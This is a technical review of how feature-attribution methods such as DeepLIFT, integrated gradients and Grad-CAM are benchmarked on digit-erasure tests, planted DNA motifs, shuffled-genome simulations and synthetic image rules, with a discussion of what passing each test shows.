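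Shrikumar and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 test images of the original class. DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule in every layer produced larger changes than the other methods based on a backward pass, and it did worse when some layers used the Rescale rule instead. Integrated gradients gave about the same result with 5 steps as with 10, and about the same as gradient × input. Guided backpropagation distinguished the classes poorly, perhaps because it discards negative gradients and so can miss that a pixel on the left arc is evidence against a 3. Unless its map is multiplied by the input, it can also give scores to black pixels, and erasing those counts toward the limit on erased pixels without changing the image.

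The same network is used to compute the maps and to score the erased images. This is reasonable in a test of faithfulness, but it limits what a high score means. Someone could ignore attribution, try erasing many sets of pixels, and keep the set that moved the log-odds furthest. With enough attempts, this search would match or beat every attribution method. The test therefore measures how close a map that takes little compute comes to the result of a search that takes far more, when the goal is to find the pixels that most change one network's log-odds.

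That question also suits some methods better than others. Erased pixels are set to 0, which is the baseline Shrikumar and colleagues used for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, and the implicit baseline of gradient × input. These methods therefore give pixels that are already black a score of zero, and the test cannot show that those pixels should have scored higher. *c-Eval* (2019) gives the example of the black gap at the top of a 4. Filling the gap with white would make a different digit, so its blackness matters to the prediction. Of the eight methods compared, only SHAP highlighted it.

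A black reference is much easier to defend for digits, where black means "no ink", than for photographs. The Kundaje Lab calls the choice of reference an open problem. It reports that on CIFAR-10, using a blurred copy of the input as the reference made the outlines of objects stand out, while a black reference gave more confusing maps.

The tie between integrated gradients and gradient × input is probably the most useful result for judging transfer. Saturation may be rare on MNIST, but it occurs on photographs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, a large classifier of photographs, along the path from a baseline to the full image. The score for the correct class rises early and then flattens, which is the kind of saturation integrated gradients was designed to handle. A digit test without saturation cannot measure how well a method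 handles it, so the tie on digits does not justify using gradient × input on photographs to save compute.

Even on digits, whether an attribution method works can depend on the network's activation function. Ancona and colleagues made attribution maps of MNIST digits with four networks that used different activation functions. The basic form of LRP failed to give meaningful maps with sigmoid and softplus, because these functions do not return 0 for an input of 0. Testing LRP only on a ReLU network would not have revealed the problem.

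### How others changed the digit test

Lundberg and Lee used the same trained network to support SHAP, and readers sometimes treat the two experiments as one. They reported only the conversion from 8 to 3, on 20 random images instead of 1,000, again masking 20 percent of the pixels. They compared SHAP, LIME and two versions of DeepLIFT, the original and a newer one that comes closer to Shapley values. They did not include integrated gradients, gradient × input or guided backpropagation. They found that estimates closer to the Shapley value changed the log-odds more.

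Both DeepLIFT versions explained the normalised raw scores, while SHAP and LIME explained the network's final output, so the methods differed in what they explained as well as how they explained it. Lundberg and Lee also modified LIME to work on single pixels, to improve its performance, and gave both LIME and SHAP 50,000 samples. Their result agrees with the earlier one in that RevealCancel also approximates Shapley values, but it adds little evidence because it comes from 20 images, one conversion and the same network.

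*c-Eval* tested the same classifier with a different score. It holds fixed the 10 percent of pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how much the rest must change before the prediction flips. If the fixed pixels matter, the change has to be large. On 1,000 images, the ranking of methods matched the log-odds ranking except for DeepLIFT's position on 4s and 8s. DeepLIFT had won the original test.

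When the same experiments were run on 700 larger colour photographs from Caltech101, DeepLIFT's results got worse and Grad-CAM's improved. *c-Eval* suggests that DeepLIFT may have done worse because nobody had calibrated its reference for colour images. Grad-CAM had been at a disadvantage on the smaller CIFAR-10 images because the network's last convolutional layer had only four cells, which left four regions to choose from. The ranking of methods on small images therefore depended partly on image size and reference, and it did not hold on larger images.

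*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) drops the target class from the test. It masks the top-ranked pixels of 1,000 test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10 and plots how far the log-odds fall as the masked share grows. The curve shows more than a single cut-off at 20 percent would, since one method may do better when few pixels are masked and another when many are.

Researchers still use 3 and 8 without erasing any pixels. *Hide&Seek* (2026) compares five methods on these two digits, acknowledges that the ground truth is unknown, and checks whether each method picks patches on the left arcs. Only two did so consistently, including the one the paper introduces. But SHAP explained a model made of decision trees, LIME explained a separate neural network, and the other three explained their own predictors. All these models reached at least 99.1 percent accuracy, but equally accurate models can rely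 on different pixels. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a method that missed the left arcs produced a bad map or an accurate map of a model that relied on other pixels.

### Planting GATA1 and TAL1 in random DNA

Each input in the DNA test has 200 bases. The tester draws each base at random, with a probability of 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G. The tester then adds motifs for the transcription factors GATA1 and TAL1 at random positions that don't overlap. Each copy of a motif is drawn separately from that motif's table of base frequencies, so some copies match the ideal pattern more closely than others. SHAP's *DeepExplainer Genomics Example*, a notebook that reuses the data, identifies the two tables as GATA_disc1 and TAL1_known1.

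| Share of sequences | GATA1 copies | TAL1 copies | "Both" label | "GATA1" label | "TAL1" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network learns to predict the three labels. It has two convolutional layers, a step that averages over the whole sequence, and one fully connected layer. In the code, the labels are outputs 0, 1 and 2, in the same order as in the table.

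The equal quarters give the tester control that a genome does not offer. Half of the sequences with a GATA1 motif also have a TAL1 motif, and so do half of those without one. The presence of TAL1 therefore carries no information that would help the network predict the GATA1 label. If a map gives TAL1 a high score for that label, a correlation between the motifs in the data is unlikely to be the cause.

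To score a method, the tester finds the five stretches of each test sequence that best match each motif, by log-odds against background DNA, and adds up the attribution inside each stretch. A scatter plot shows each stretch's total attribution against its match strength. *deepexplain vs deeplift*, a notebook on the same simulation, loads 800 test sequences. It also warns users of shuffled reference sequences to add up the scores in all four channels at each position. If the sequence has an A where the reference has a C, part of the credit is in the C channel, and a plot of the separate channels would show several letters at one position.

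Shrikumar and colleagues wanted a method to do five things:

- give TAL1 matches high scores for the TAL1 output
- give TAL1 matches low scores for the GATA1 output
- give stronger matches higher scores than weaker ones
- give both motifs high scores for the "both" output
- give a motif a higher score for the "both" output when the other motif is also present

The first two apply to GATA1 with the roles swapped. The fourth depends on a disputed view of how to assign credit in the minimum network. Someone who gives all the credit to the smaller input would not count a zero for one motif as an error.

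Scoring by the strength of the match is sensible because motifs also occur by chance. The string CAGATG, a strong TAL1 pattern, has a probability of 0.2³ × 0.3³, or about 0.0002, at any one position. With 195 possible starting positions, it appears by chance in about one random sequence in 24. The four letters GATA occur by chance about once per sequence on average, so they cannot identify a planted GATA1 motif on their own, and the network has to use the letters around them. Because the network cannot distinguish planted copies from accidental ones, a score based only on the planted positions would penalise a method for correctly showing that the network had responded to an accidental copy.

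The tester should also check that the network has learned the planted rule, because if it has learned the rule imperfectly, a map can disagree with the planted answer and still be faithful to the network. *inMOTIFin* (2025), a program for simulating regulatory DNA, does this directly for a similar model with outputs for GATA, TAL and both, by inserting the motifs into 1,000 background sequences and recording how much each output changes. The five small networks in *BaGGLS* (2025) show the need for this check. Trained on 35,000 synthetic sequences of 500 bases with real motifs planted in them, they reached an average AUC of 0.91, where 1 would mean perfect separation of the classes.

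### Results on planted motifs

In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which positive sequences had to contain the exact strings GATA and CAGATG. DeepLIFT gave large scores to both. The 2017 test separated the methods more clearly.

| Method | Digit conversion | Planted motifs |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Poor | Gave TAL1 a score for the GATA1 output and did not show that the motifs work together |
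| Gradient × input | Below RevealCancel | Sometimes missed TAL1 for the "both" output, and scores jumped at a threshold |
| Integrated gradients | Level with gradient × input | Sometimes missed TAL1 for the "both" output, but scores rose gradually |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale in all layers | Below RevealCancel | Sometimes missed TAL1 for the "both" output, but scores rose gradually |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in all layers | Best | Found both motifs, with more noise |
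| DeepLIFT, Rescale in convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the last | Below RevealCancel in all layers | Found both motifs, with less noise |

On the DNA data, Shrikumar and colleagues multiplied the guided backpropagation map by the input's difference from the reference, because this worked better than the plain map. It still assigned importance to TAL1 matches for the GATA1 output. Its scores, like those of gradient × input, rose suddenly at a match strength of about 7 and then hardly distinguished good matches from very good ones. This is the ReLU threshold problem in a trained network, and it can give far too much credit to a weak match such as CAGTTG, which is one letter away from CAGATG.

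A "missed TAL1" in the table is a strong TAL1 match, in a sequence with both motifs, that got a total score of zero or less for the "both" output. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer eliminated these misses. Guided backpropagation also had none, so a benchmark that counted only missed motifs would have misleadingly ranked it level with the best DeepLIFT variant.

RevealCancel's scores also fell into tiers according to how many copies of a motif the sequence contained. The method divides the credit for the presence of TAL1 among all its copies, so each of three copies in a sequence scores lower than a lone copy of the same strength. This is fair, but a biologist who ranked binding sites across sequences by score would partly be ranking them by how many copies each sequence contained.

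The best DeepLIFT settings differed between the two tests. Using RevealCancel in every layer worked best on digits but was noisier on DNA, where Rescale worked better in the convolutional layers. Shrikumar and colleagues explain this by saying that RevealCancel gives scores to noise in those layers, which is plausible, but the explanation came after the result. Someone who had tuned DeepLIFT on digits alone would have used the wrong setting on a small, artificial DNA problem, which is much closer to the digit task than a model of a real genome is.

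Many people who use DeepLIFT also don't run the version that passed, which uses the RevealCancel rule. According to Kundaje Lab, the versions in two popular packages, SHAP and DeepExplain, use only the Rescale rule. *deepexplain vs deeplift* found that DeepExplain's scores differed from those of the original Rescale code by at most about 0.000003. These packages support many more types of network than the original code, so a researcher with a large genomic model will probably use one of them. That researcher cannot cite RevealCancel's success as support, because the Rescale rule sometimes missed TAL1 in the same test.

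### What a pass is worth

Both tests need few resources. The tester controls every letter of the DNA sequences, can generate as many as needed, and can change one thing at a time. This control is most useful for rejecting methods. If a method highlights TAL1 for an output that depends only on GATA1, in random DNA with no correlation between the two, there is little reason to trust it on a genome, where it can go wrong in many more ways.

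A developer can safely reject a method that fails a toy benchmark only if the cause of the failure also exists in the real model. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients in a network of any size, so its failure to separate classes is likely to persist. Grad-CAM did badly on small images because the last layer of a small network has few cells. It improved on larger photographs, so rejecting it based on the small images would have been a mistake.

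A pass is weaker evidence, mainly because the DNA test leaves out features of real DNA. The motifs are short and randomly placed, so a method doesn't have to deal with rules about their order or spacing. Only two transcription factors matter, and they matter in the same way in every sequence. The background also has no structure, whereas real DNA has a strong bias against the pair CG, as a comment in *deepexplain vs deeplift* points out. Shuffling the letters completely gives a suitable reference for the simulation but not for real sequences, where the notebook recommends a shuffle that preserves neighbouring pairs.

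The "both" output also resembles the minimum network, the example that Shrikumar and colleagues used to motivate RevealCancel. The result is still informative, because they could not be sure that a trained network would combine the motifs in a way that caused the same problem. But they already had this problem in mind when they developed RevealCancel, so its success here is little evidence that it would fix failures they had not thought of.

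Results from planted-motif tests also need to be compared with chance. If a tester counts how many top-ranked positions fall inside a planted motif, a map that ranks positions at random will score 5 percent on average for one 10-base motif in a 200-base sequence, 2 percent for one in a 500-base sequence, and 15 percent for three copies in 200 bases. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) calculates that this chance level varies 3.6-fold across 268 transcription factors, entirely because of the geometry of the motifs. A method could therefore seem to find one factor's sites three times as well as another's while doing no better than chance on either.

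The digit test has a chance level too, because erasing pixels at random also damages an 8. Anyone who repeats the test should therefore report the change from erasing the same number of randomly chosen lit pixels, and the log-odds for a completely black image. If the network already scores 3 above 8 on the black image, part of any conversion comes from that default rather than from the pixels the method chose.

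Integrated gradients tied with gradient × input on digits and gave smoother scores on the planted motifs. However, *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* found that it sometimes did worse than gradient × input on simulated sequences closer to real DNA, so the first two results don't reliably predict how the methods will compare on other DNA.

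## Making simulated DNA more like the genome

Planting motifs in random letters gives testers a known answer but makes the problem easier than it is in real DNA, where nobody knows the full answer. As a compromise, Eva Prakash and two of DeepLIFT's developers, Avanti Shrikumar and Anshul Kundaje, took real stretches of the human genome, scrambled everything except the motifs they could find, and trained networks on the result. They compared several methods in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (2022). Some had already done well on planted motifs, so their results show fairly directly which of those successes carry over to harder data.

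### Keeping the motifs and scrambling the rest

The real sequences came from regions of open chromatin in five human cell lines: A549, GM12878, H1, HepG2 and K562. Each region is 400 bases long, with the strongest signal at its centre. For each cell line, the positive examples are regions open in that line, and the negative examples are regions open in some other cell type but not in that line. A network therefore can't succeed just by learning features common to all open regions.

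Prakash and colleagues turned these regions into simulated ones in five steps:

1. They ran HOMER, a motif-discovery program, to find patterns that are more common in the positive regions than in the negative ones.
2. They ran FIMO, a motif scanner, to locate the copies of these motifs in both sets. They kept a motif only if it had at least 1,000 copies in the positive regions and was at least 1.25 times as dense there as in the negative ones, with copies near the centre counting for more.
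3. They shuffled each positive region, keeping the counts of neighbouring letter pairs, and put every motif copy back where it had been, with its original letters.
4. For each negative region, they shuffled a randomly chosen positive region in the same way and inserted the negative region's motif copies at their original positions.
5. They ran FIMO again to mark any motifs that the shuffling had created by accident.

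Suppose a positive region has a GATA1 motif at position 190 and another factor's motif at position 214. In the simulated version, the letters around them are new, but the two motifs are still 24 bases apart and near the centre. Nobody fully knows the rules that govern where motifs occur in the genome, but this procedure preserves their placement without having to specify those rules. The negative regions contain motifs too, so a network has to learn which combinations and positions matter.

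Step 4 stops the network from using the overall mix of letters as a shortcut. Matching only GC content may not be enough. In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, a model learned to distinguish binding sites of the factor TBP from other genomic windows with similar GC content. It gave completely random sequences an average score of 0.983 and the true sites 0.745. An attribution map of that model can miss the TBP motif and still be faithful, because the model hardly relies on the motif. Prakash and colleagues used shuffled positive regions as the background for both classes, so the letter pairs match as well.

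### Scoring 19 algorithms

For each cell line, they fine-tuned two published models, DeepSEA Beluga and Basset, which were already trained on real genomic data. On test sequences, the DeepSEA networks reached an AUC of 0.795 to 0.845 and the Basset networks 0.767 to 0.806. They also trained a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, which compared sequences by the short, gapped patterns they shared. The 19 algorithms compared were ISM, gradient × input, several versions each of DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, and GkmExplain, a method for the SVM.

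To score a map, they ranked the positions of a sequence by the absolute value of their attributions and treated the positions inside motifs as the right answers. At any point in the ranking, precision is the share of positions so far that lie in a motif, and recall is the share of all motif positions found so far. The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a short sequence has three motif positions, and they rank first, second and fifth. Precision at those points is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5. The average of the three, 0.87, is a common estimate of the area. A perfect map scores 1, while a random ranking of a long sequence scores about the share of positions that lie in motifs.

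Prakash and colleagues averaged this score over 10,000 training sequences per cell line, those that the DeepSEA network most strongly predicted to be open. The results may not hold for sequences with weaker predictions. A map that only favoured the centre of each sequence would also beat a random ranking, because real motifs cluster there. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* found that, for five transcription factors in windows centred on binding sites, this clustering alone multiplies the overlap expected by chance by 1.6 to 2.0.

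### What carried over from planted motifs

Zheng, Lamkin and colleagues (2021) wanted to know why a transcription factor binds some copies of its motif in the genome and not others. In *Deep neural networks identify sequence context features predictive of transcription factor binding*, they adapted the 2017 test with GATA1 and TAL1 to choose an attribution method for this question. Their simulated sequences had 1,000 bases of random DNA with a GATA1 motif in the centre. Positive sequences also contained up to three TAL1 motifs, and negative ones contained none.

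ISM generally picked out individual bases best, but it took about a hundred times as long as the other methods. DeepLIFT found more of the planted motif copies, while a variant of Grad-CAM pinpointed single bases better. Zheng and colleagues chose the Grad-CAM variant because it was fast and accurate, and because DeepLIFT could not run on their most accurate type of network.

| Method | On planted motifs | On the more realistic simulation |
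|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale in all layers | Sometimes missed TAL1 for the "both" output | Close to the version with RevealCancel |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in the dense layers | Found both motifs | Near the top, with a slight gain over Rescale on Basset networks |
| ISM | Generally best at picking single bases | Usually second to DeepLIFT |
| Integrated gradients | Smoother scores than gradient × input | Sometimes worse than gradient × input |
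| Grad-CAM variant | Better than DeepLIFT at picking single bases | Poor, especially on DeepSEA networks |

DeepLIFT's good performance carried over, but the advantage of RevealCancel mostly did not. The choice of reference mattered more. Shuffled copies of the sequence consistently worked better as references than a fixed reference, and the gain levelled off after about 20 copies. People who run DeepLIFT through SHAP or DeepExplain, which support only the Rescale rule, probably lose little by not having RevealCancel, as long as they don't default to an all-zeros reference.

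DeepLIFT won a test run by its own developers, so the result deserves some caution, although RevealCancel, which they also invented, showed little benefit in the same test. The error bars reflect variation between sequences but not between training runs, so retraining the networks might change small differences between methods.

The quality of the model also limited the quality of the maps. The best maps came from the more accurate DeepSEA networks. On the Basset networks, the best attribution methods did only about as well as GkmExplain did on the much simpler SVM.

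### Why integrated gradients fell behind

Integrated gradients was designed to handle saturation, so it should have beaten gradient × input. Increasing the number of steps along the path from 10 to 20 barely changed the scores. Prakash and colleagues suspect the path itself is the problem. If the reference has a C where the sequence has an A, the halfway point is half C and half A. The network was never trained on such inputs, so its output there may be meaningless.

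They plotted the networks' outputs along the path for A549 and found that the outputs did not move smoothly from the reference value to the final value. Some first moved away from the final value. The completeness check cannot detect this. If the output starts at 0, falls to −2 and ends at 4, the attributions still add up to 4, even though many of the slopes used to calculate them came from inputs unlike any DNA.

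DeepLIFT did better than integrated gradients with the same shuffled references, possibly because it compares the network's activations on two ordinary sequences and uses no inputs in between. It also takes less computation. With 20 references and 20 steps, integrated gradients needs 400 gradient computations per sequence, compared with one for gradient × input. Jha and colleagues had earlier found that the straight path worked poorly for models of RNA splicing and tried curved paths instead. Prakash and colleagues think curved paths are worth trying on regulatory DNA.

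### How averaging misled Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, but Zheng and colleagues used the first, where each detector covers only a few bases. They multiplied the result by the gradient at the input to get a score for every base. They kept Grad-CAM's central step, which averages each detector's gradient over all positions to get a single weight for that detector.

A detector applied at four positions might find matches at positions 1 and 3. Only the match at position 3 might affect the output, perhaps because it is near the centre of the region or next to a partner's motif.

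activations: (1, 0, 1, 0)

gradients: (0, 0, 1, 0)

Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of 0.25 and multiplies all the activations by it:

Grad-CAM: 0.25 × (1, 0, 1, 0) = (0.25, 0, 0.25, 0)

Multiplying each activation by its own gradient keeps the difference between the two matches:

gradient × activation: (0, 0, 1, 0)

On the simple TAL1 task, a match is worth about the same wherever it occurs. If the gradient is 0.5 at every position, the average is also 0.5, and both methods return (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). That test therefore could not reveal the differences between positions that averaging removes.

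The extra multiplication by the input gradient can correct some of the error, since that gradient may be close to zero at the bases under the irrelevant match, but it cannot change a score that is already zero. Suppose the match at position 1 lowers the output and the match at position 3 raises it by the same amount, so that the gradients are (−1, 0, 1, 0). They average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives zero everywhere, with or without the extra multiplication, while gradient × activation gives (−1, 0, 1, 0).

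Prakash and colleagues tested this explanation by computing gradient × activation at the same layer. On the DeepSEA networks, it did much better than first-layer Grad-CAM. On the Basset networks, it did clearly better in three cell lines, slightly better in GM12878, and slightly worse in K562. This difference between the architectures is also consistent with the explanation. A first-layer detector covers 8 bases in the DeepSEA network and 19 in the Basset network. A long detector can match a whole motif by itself, so its importance depends less on which other detectors are active nearby.

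Networks with several layers of short detectors tend to be more accurate than networks with long detectors, so choosing long detectors just to get better results from Grad-CAM wouldn't be worth it. Using Grad-CAM at the last layer didn't help.

Prakash and colleagues suspect that the TAL1 test was too easy because the motif's core, CAGATG, is only six bases long and fits inside a single 8-base detector. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in sequence length, number of motifs and scoring. A cleaner test would repeat the TAL1 simulation with one change: a TAL1 motif would count only in the middle of the sequence.

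Zheng and colleagues then applied their variant to real binding data for 38 transcription factors. They found, for example, that the bases that matter for CTCF are right next to its motif, while those for YY1 are spread over the whole 1,000-base sequence. The high-scoring stretches also included the motifs of several known binding partners, so the maps clearly have some value. But the simulation used to justify the method is now weak support for the finer details, such as which of several copies of a motif matters.

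### Whether ISM or the answer key was wrong

ISM measures exactly how a mutation changes the network's output, so its lower score than DeepLIFT's is surprising. Prakash and colleagues offer two explanations. Changing one base may not be enough to disrupt a motif or bring the output down from saturation, in which case ISM misses a motif that the network uses. Or the network may not use some of the motifs, and ISM gets a lower score for correctly showing this.

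The second explanation is a serious possibility because a simulated region is labeled open if the original region was open. Prakash and colleagues therefore know where the motifs are but not which ones made the region open. Many motif copies in real DNA do nothing. Zheng and colleagues found that in GM12878 cells, the factor SP1 binds fewer than 1 percent of the roughly 3.6 million copies of its motif in the genome. The share is probably much higher inside open regions, but the scoring likely still counts some inactive copies as right answers.

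The shuffling may also have destroyed weak motifs that made some regions open but that HOMER missed. The simulated versions of those regions would still be positive examples, despite lacking the motifs. This may help explain why the networks were only moderately accurate.

How researchers turn ISM results into one score per base also matters. GATA1 recognises both GATAA and GATAG, so replacing the last letter of GATAA with G barely lowers the model's output. If the other two replacements each lower it by 0.9, the average drop is about 0.6 and the largest is 0.9. Prakash and colleagues used the average, while Zheng and colleagues used the largest change. This difference, rather than the harder data, may explain some of ISM's fall from first place to second.

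A tester could separate the two explanations by scrambling a whole motif copy and running the network again. If the output drops, the network was using the motif and single-base ISM missed it. If the output stays the same, the tester must also scramble similar copies at the same time, in case one was compensating for another. If the output still doesn't change, the map correctly omitted the motif. Prakash and colleagues suggest mutating several neighbouring bases at once, and building a simulation that explicitly defines which surrounding features a motif needs.

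The scoring may also favour blurry maps, because it counts every position inside a motif equally, including positions where almost any base can appear. DeepLIFT sometimes scored higher when Prakash and colleagues computed it at the first convolutional layer and spread the result over the bases each detector covers. They see this as a promising direction, but some of the improvement may come from filling in the gaps inside motifs. Grad-CAM's failure is more convincing than ISM's small deficit because it was large and the way the method works clearly explains it.

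### Finding the motifs but not the rule

Another way to establish the correct answer is to specify the rule that produces the labels and check whether the attribution maps reflect it. *Beyond Motif Localization* (2026) does this with synthetic DNA whose labels depend on the order, spacing or logical combination of motifs. It tests whether five attribution methods highlight the motifs, then uses a new metric, the Grammar Satisfiability Score, to check whether the signs of the attributions satisfy the rule.

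Suppose a sequence is active only if it contains motif A and lacks motif B. If both are present, a map consistent with the rule should give A a positive score and B a negative one. A map that gives both a positive score marks the right positions but misrepresents the rule. Prakash and colleagues' scoring would not detect this error because it ignores the sign.

Methods that located the motifs well still did poorly on the logic of rules that required several motifs together or depended on context. The saliency maps also kept their structure as the networks' parameters became more random, which suggests that some of it did not come from what the networks had learned.

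Part of the problem is that one score per motif cannot describe the rule for combining motifs, as the saturating and minimum networks showed. The table compares the rules of those two networks with one in which each motif adds half, for a sequence that contains both A and B. All three rules give the same Shapley values.

| Rule | Output with both | With A only | With B only | With neither | Shapley values for A and B | Interaction |
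|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

The last column separates them:

interaction = output with both − output with A only − output with B only + output with neither

Second-order ISM applies this idea by mutating two places at once. The 2026 review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* describes attribution maps as a first-order view and lists second-order ISM among the tools for studying pairs. Other tools include DFIM, which combines mutations with an attribution method, and SQUID, which fits a simpler model whose parameters correspond to motifs and their interactions.

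Testing every pair of bases in a 400-base sequence takes about 718,000 runs of the network, because there are 79,800 pairs and each has nine combinations of replacement letters. Testing ten motifs against each other involves only 45 pairs, but the tester has to know where the motifs are. A first-order map can help locate them.

Interactions also matter in networks trained on real measurements. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* describes a network that predicts how strongly the yeast protein Cbf1 binds DNA, given the five bases on either side of a fixed core. A linear model reproduced the network's predictions well only when it included terms for pairs of these bases.

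Statistics on many maps can recover some of this information. *BaGGLS* planted the two halves of the REST motif with a fixed order and spacing, and computed integrated gradients for networks trained on the resulting sequences. It then fitted a regression to the scores of 755 known motifs and 745 products of two motifs' scores. The product for the two REST halves was among the 20 strongest of these 1,500 terms in 82.7 percent of the test sets. Its median rank was 4, compared with 15 and 14 for the halves alone. However, a high product shows only that the two halves tend to score highly together. *BaGGLS* also notes that the method cannot recover an interaction that the network failed to learn.

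Some networks fail to learn such rules. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) tested genomic language models, which learn general patterns from large amounts of DNA, on promoters whose elements have to be in the right places. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.52 on its measure of sensitivity to position, where 0.5 is chance. The likelihood they assigned to a sequence rose steadily with its share of A and T, even when the motifs stayed the same. A faithful attribution map of such a model would not show the positional rule.

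### What simulators let a tester vary

*seqgra* (Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford, 2022) is software for writing such rules. In the simplest case, each class has its own fixed string at the centre of the sequence. The tester can then replace the string with a variable motif, move it to random positions, make the class depend on a combination of motifs, or keep the motifs the same and let only their order or spacing differ between classes. The program records which positions carry information about the class. Making one change at a time could show which complication causes an attribution method to fail, which comparing the TAL1 test with Prakash and colleagues' data cannot show.

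Krismer and colleagues also tested transfer to real data. They simulated the motifs of SOX2 and POU5F1, two factors that bind side by side, with gaps of 0 to 3 bases. They trained two types of network on these sequences and on real binding data. The network with convolutional detectors did better on both. Integrated gradients showed that it relied almost entirely on the motifs in the real data, while the network without convolutional detectors did not. This is encouraging evidence that simulation can help choose a network, but it doesn't show whether simulation can rank attribution methods, because all the attribution maps came from integrated gradients. Krismer and colleagues also warn that a model can do well on both kinds of data even if the simulated rules differ from the real ones.

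*inMOTIFin* gives the tester more control over the sequences. The background can be random letters, shuffled real DNA, or new sequences generated by a statistical model of real DNA. The tester can set how variable each motif is, how many copies a sequence contains, which way they face, how far apart they are, and which motifs tend to occur together.

Its developers also used a language model, HyenaDNA, to check how realistic the sequences were. Sequences rich in G and C scored as the most realistic, and inserting motifs made no significant difference. This is some evidence about the background, but very little about whether the motifs are arranged realistically. HyenaDNA was also one of the models that performed near chance in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, scoring 0.48 for sensitivity to position.

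A tester who doesn't trust any artificial background can use *inMOTIFin* to edit real sequences by changing single letters, masking a motif or moving it. For example, moving one motif from the centre of a real region to its edge shows whether the network's output depends on the motif's position. If the output falls sharply but the motif's attribution stays the same, the attribution map doesn't reflect an effect of position that the network has learned.

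## Building artificial images with a known answer

Like simulated DNA, image tests harder than digits give up some realism in exchange for a known answer. The tester puts objects into pictures, decides which of them determine the label, and trains a network on the pictures. An attribution map should then highlight the objects that determine the label, provided the network learned the intended rule. The main image tests differ in how much they assume that the network learned this rule and how carefully they check.

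### Choosing the rule before training the network

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that detects baseball bats. The network might rely on the bat itself or on the presence of a hitter and a glove. In the second case, a saliency map that highlights the bat looks right but doesn't show what the network used. The paper's benchmark, SMERF, is a simplified version of this problem, with a letter in place of the bat and two boxes in place of the hitter and the glove.

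Each image has 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects at random positions on a black background. It contains an A, a B or no letter, and it may or may not contain a big box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of image, which Kim and colleagues call buckets. They create a rule by choosing which buckets get the label 1:

| Type of rule | The label is 1 if |
|---|---|
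| Simple | the big box is present |
| Simple | the letter is B |
| Complex | both boxes are present |
| Complex | with a small box: the big box is present; without one: the letter is B |
| Complex | with a big box: the small box is present; without one: the letter is B |
| Complex | with a small box: the letter is B; without one: the big box is present |
| Complex | with a big box: the letter is B; without one: the small box is present |

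If the label depends on the letter and the image has none, there is no right label, so training leaves that bucket out.

The buckets also make it possible to check what the network learned. Suppose the rule is that the big box must be present. If the network is right on unseen images with a big box and an A, a big box and a B, and each letter alone, the letter cannot be what decides its answer. Accuracy in every bucket was 100 percent for the simple rules and at least 90 percent for the complex ones, so under the complex rules the network got up to one image in ten wrong in the worst bucket.

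### How scores fell as the rules became complex

Kim and colleagues tested ten leading methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, the related DeconvNet, integrated gradients, LRP, the related deep Taylor decomposition, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, and a version of SHAP for deep networks. They also scored gradient × input. Their main score is the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the relevant objects. A map counts as a success if this share is above 0.5, and as a failure if the irrelevant objects get more attribution than the relevant ones.

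| Methods | Simple rules | Complex rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation | Weak | Weak |
| Grad-CAM, SHAP for deep networks | Fairly good on average | Large drop |
| Integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT | Good on average | Barely reach 0.5 on average |

Only DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule succeeded on both simple rules in every bucket that contained relevant and irrelevant objects. A version of LRP was the only method to do this for any of the five complex rules, and it did so only for the rule that requires both boxes. The hardest images for the fifth rule in the table contained a big box and a B. On these images, 13 of the 15 method variants got their lowest score for that rule, and all 13 scores were below 0.5.

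Kim and colleagues needed a larger network and more training images for most of the complex rules, so they didn't always test simple and complex rules under the same conditions. But scores also fell when they repeated the experiment with AlexNet and VGG16, two standard image networks, so the change of network probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

The maps were not much help to someone who didn't know the rule. Integrated gradients, one of the best methods in the test, highlighted essentially every object in the image no matter which rule the network had learned.

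### When the answer key is open to dispute

Some of these failures depend on a choice about how to share credit. Under the fifth rule, the image with a big box and a B has the label 0, because it has a big box but no small one. Removing the letter leaves the label at 0, while removing the box changes it to 1. Under the answer key, a map should therefore highlight the box and avoid the letter.

A Shapley value also considers what happens when the letter is added to an empty image. Let u be the network's output for an empty image, and suppose the network otherwise follows the rule exactly:

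letter: ½[(1 − u) + (0 − 0)] = (1 − u)/2

big box: ½[(0 − u) + (0 − 1)] = −(1 + u)/2

If u is 0, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. Only half of the absolute attribution is then inside the box, so even exact Shapley values would miss the threshold for success. If u is 0.5, the scores are 0.25 and −0.75, and they would pass. But the network was never trained on an empty image, because such an image has no correct label, so the value of u is more or less arbitrary. Every method that uses a black baseline depends on it.

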